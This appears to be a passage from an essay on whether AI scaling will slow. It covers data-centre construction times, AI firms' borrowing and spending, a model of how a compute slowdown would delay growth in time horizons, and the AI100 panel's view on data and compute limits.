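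OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years. But if each tenfold increase adds a year to the time a step takes, each 2.2-fold step takes four months longer than the one before. If the first step takes 12 months, the fifth takes 28, and the whole increase takes over nine years. Epoch similarly projects a delay in the trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

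The result depends heavily on the extra time per tenfold increase. Epoch concedes that this could be as short as four months, which in the same calculation gives a total of under seven years and a delay of about a year and a half instead of four. Determined companies can also build faster than the table suggests. Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical, though Meta expects its Hyperion cluster to take four or five years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and governments could pay for several stages at once.

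Epoch also assumes that investors wait for evidence of returns, which looks doubtful given how much they lent in 2026. If investors do not wait, construction still takes years, but companies can build several generations of data centre at the same time.

### Capital

By December 2026, AI companies and their suppliers had issued more than $500 billion of debt that year, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). The technology giants that run large cloud data centres issued $279 billion of this, more than two and a half times what they borrowed in all of 2025.

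Lenders have become more selective. In three months, the extra interest they demand for the risk of default rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and by 1.78 points for the software and cloud company Oracle. With that increase, borrowing $10 billion would cost CoreWeave about $557 million more a year. Companies that can pay for data centres out of steady profits are much less exposed to higher borrowing costs.

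Developers' accounts show why they need outside money. Világgazdaság cites a report that OpenAI might spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, on expected revenue of $35 billion. That shortfall would be about 80% larger than earlier forecasts. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, only 27% of which went on serving paying customers. The rest went mostly on training, research and free users.

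Going by its figures, Anthropic could cut most of its spending on compute without turning away paying customers if investors lost patience, so a financial shock need not destroy the company. But the cuts would fall on the research and training that produce better models. Narayanan and Kapoor expected developers to make this kind of business decision to stop scaling.

Spending also cannot keep multiplying for long, even if the returns are good. If a company's $1 trillion of compute grew 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth $10 trillion about three years later, or around 8% of current annual world output. Cheaper chips would let compute grow faster than spending, and a large rise in economic output due to AI would make more money available. Without such a rise, today's growth in spending would have to slow within about a decade. *GATE* nevertheless finds that the optimal immediate investment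 in AI is $25 trillion. Epoch's essay on lead times calls this result dubious because the model largely leaves out construction time.

Companies may also slow down for reasons unrelated to physical inputs. Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and cited safety.

### Time horizons if compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much such a slowdown would delay AI progress. They assume that an AI model's time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency improves only through experiments, whose number and size depend on compute. After a short adjustment, this gives

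growth of efficiency = r × growth of experimental compute

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

Growth here means the rate of change of a quantity's logarithm, so quadrupling every year is twice the growth of doubling every year. The constant r measures how much algorithms improve as experiments increase, and γ measures how much the horizon lengthens as effective compute increases. If the two kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth is proportional to that rate, so halving the rate halves the horizon's growth.

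For example, suppose that compute has been growing fourfold a year and the time horizon has been doubling every seven months. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, the doubling time becomes 14 months, and a tenfold longer horizon takes nearly four years instead of two. The forecast is much milder if algorithms improve independently of compute. The last column of this table supposes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year whatever happens to compute:

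| Compute growth per year | Doubling time if algorithms depend on compute | Doubling time if algorithms triple in efficiency every year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 7 months |
| 3-fold | 8.8 months | 7.9 months |
| 2-fold | 14 months | 9.7 months |
| 1.5-fold | 24 months | 11.6 months |
| None | no further growth | 15.8 months |

Whitfill and colleagues say that their assumptions rule out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which automated researchers speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. If AI labour became able to make up for a shortage of experiments, their forecast would fail from that point. Adding human researchers to the model changes the forecast much less. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

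The delay estimates use OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which imply that growth will slow from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Easier milestones are delayed less because models pass them before the slowdown begins. A one-week horizon at 50% success would be delayed by only two years.

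Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same methods and differ only in compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. But most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the lines levelled off somewhat at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

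This check concerns the effect of training compute. It does not test the assumption that produces the exact proportion, which is that algorithms depend on compute. The historical record cannot test that assumption either, because compute and time horizons grew at steady rates, and anything else that grew steadily over the same years, such as research staff, would fit the growth in time horizons equally well.

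Evidence since 2024 suggests that time horizons do not grow in exact proportion to compute. Estimates of the horizons' doubling time have fallen from seven months to about four. Compute and horizons at OpenAI had been growing at nearly the same rate, so the model implies that OpenAI's compute for training and experiments must now be growing about eightfold a year. The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. One company's compute can grow faster than the world's for a while, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubled pace at Anthropic. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning probably account for part of the difference, and the model's measure of compute leaves out inference.

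If growth in horizons can speed up without a matching rise in compute growth, it need not slow in proportion to compute growth either. A large slowdown in compute growth would still matter, because the new methods use a lot of compute and some algorithms save more compute at larger scale. The fourteen-month figure is therefore best read as a rough upper estimate of the doubling time after such a slowdown, unless the returns to compute also shrink. The levelling-off is a hint that they might.

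### Which limits the AI100 panel means

The most prominent recent statement that limits are near comes from *AI Goes Mainstream*, the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published in November 2026. AI100 is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel for this report. According to Smith's (2026) summary, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years but finds that scaling is running into constraints of data and compute.

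According to Constantin, the specific limits the panel has in mind are that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. Neither is set by physics. How much the cost of compute constrains scaling depends on what the resulting models can earn, and the panel is pessimistic about that. It finds no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns and concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way."

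That is better evidence that spending will slow than that capability will plateau. The panel expects developers to turn to better algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning. It also expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. Its warning, like Narayanan and Kapoor's in 2024, is therefore about one way of improving AI. But better algorithms may depend on large experiments, and longer reasoning uses more chips, so the price of compute would still constrain developers who turned to them.
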